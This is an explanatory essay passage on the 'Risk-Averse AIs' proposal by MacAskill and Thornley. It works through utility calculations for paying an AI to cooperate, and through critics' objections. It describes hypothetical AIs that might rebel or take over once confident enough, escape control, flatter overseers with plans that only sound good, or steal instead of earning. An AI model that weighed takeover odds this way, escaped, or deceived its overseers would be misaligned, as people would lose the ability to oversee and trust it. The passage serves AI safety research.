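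The philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley think caution could restrain even a machine with bad goals. Their paper *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026) recommends training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. Such an AI would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If its goals turned out to be bad, people could pay it to cooperate. MacAskill and Thornley think risk aversion is plausibly a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world.

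They give the AI a utility function of the form

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is its wealth in dollars and α determines how quickly extra money stops mattering. In their main example α is 0.01. Utility can never exceed 1, so owning the universe is hardly better than having $1,000. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. It also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay it the x dollars they have promised. It prefers to cooperate if

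0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which is true once x reaches about $394. Paid as a continuing wage, that comes to about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued every extra dollar equally would want more than half the universe.

Risk aversion of this kind partly solves the problem of the shrinking penalty. The machine in the earlier table valued gains in proportion to their size, so a tiny chance of punishment hardly mattered to it. A risk-averse AI with a salary worth $800 in total already has almost all the utility it can get. Thornley calculates that it would attempt a takeover only if it was more than 99.97% sure of succeeding. This caution comes from the shape of the AI's utility function and doesn't require fear, so a designer could include it while leaving out threat reactions and anxiety.

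However, no payment is enough unless the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. If it is 99% sure of being paid, about $70 is enough to make it prefer payment to a rebellion with a 50% chance of success. The amount rises to $240 for a 90% chance and $460 for a 98% chance, and no sum is enough once the chance reaches 99%. Forethought accepts that the method would fail with an AI that was nearly certain to win, but hopes that earlier, less confident AIs would accept payment to reveal their bad goals and help make later ones safe. Thornley describes risk aversion as a failsafe and good goals as the main aim.

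Too much risk aversion could also make an AI dishonest. If the AI in the example had to choose between a 51% chance of earning $394 and a 99% chance of stealing $10, it would try to earn the $394. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would try to steal the $10, because it would care much more about getting something than about how much it got.

Byrnes raised a different objection in the comments on his *Notes*. Suppose a company asks a risk-averse superintelligence how to stop a rival's AI from killing everyone. If the company pays for plans that sound good, it will get one that does, but the plan may not work. It can't threaten to fine the AI if the plan fails, because nobody would be left to collect the fine. The AI might want to stop the rival for its own safety, but then it could probably do that better by escaping and acting alone.

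He thinks people face a dilemma about how much control to keep. If they check every plan, they may reject good ones, and the AI has a reason to offer whatever will please them. If they let it act without checks, it can take what it wants at no risk. A defender of the proposal replied that this kind of AI wants the next few hundred dollars just as much however rich it is, so payment would still motivate it. That follows from the utility function, but the offer of payment won't restrain the AI if it can get the money more reliably by taking it.

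Thornley would deal with flattery by paying the AI for its work whether or not people adopted its plan, provided it did as they asked and they didn't catch it doing anything suspicious. People would add a bonus later if they survived and approved of the advice. The AI would then earn at least as much from honest advice as from flattery. Its payment would still depend partly on whether people caught it misbehaving, but an AI sure of its payment would gain very little by cheating.

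For the same reason, the AI would gain very little from the bonus. Thornley concedes that an AI holding $500 has 99.3% of its maximum utility, so the bonus can add at most 0.7%. The AI would not propose even an excellent plan if doing so carried a 0.7% risk of losing its basic payment. Paying only $100 would let the bonus add more utility, but the AI would then prefer to rebel once its chance of success rose much above 63%. Thornley also agrees that, at best, the AI would be trying to help people survive, and might not be good at it.

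Critics in the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* worried that caution might just delay a takeover until it was more likely to succeed. One argued that a reckless AI that tried early and failed would at least give the world convincing evidence of the danger. Thornley answered that an early attempt would carry a real risk of succeeding. He would rather test an AI by giving it $100 to donate to a particular charity and seeing whether it spent the money on something else. The critic thought people would take a failed takeover much more seriously.

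Thornley says he is not confident that an AI trained on small gambles would stay cautious when it had a chance at real power. When he and his co-authors tested whether small language models carried risk aversion over from low stakes to high ones, the results were good but far from perfect. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after this training, so its caution could wear off much as a learned fear of lying could.
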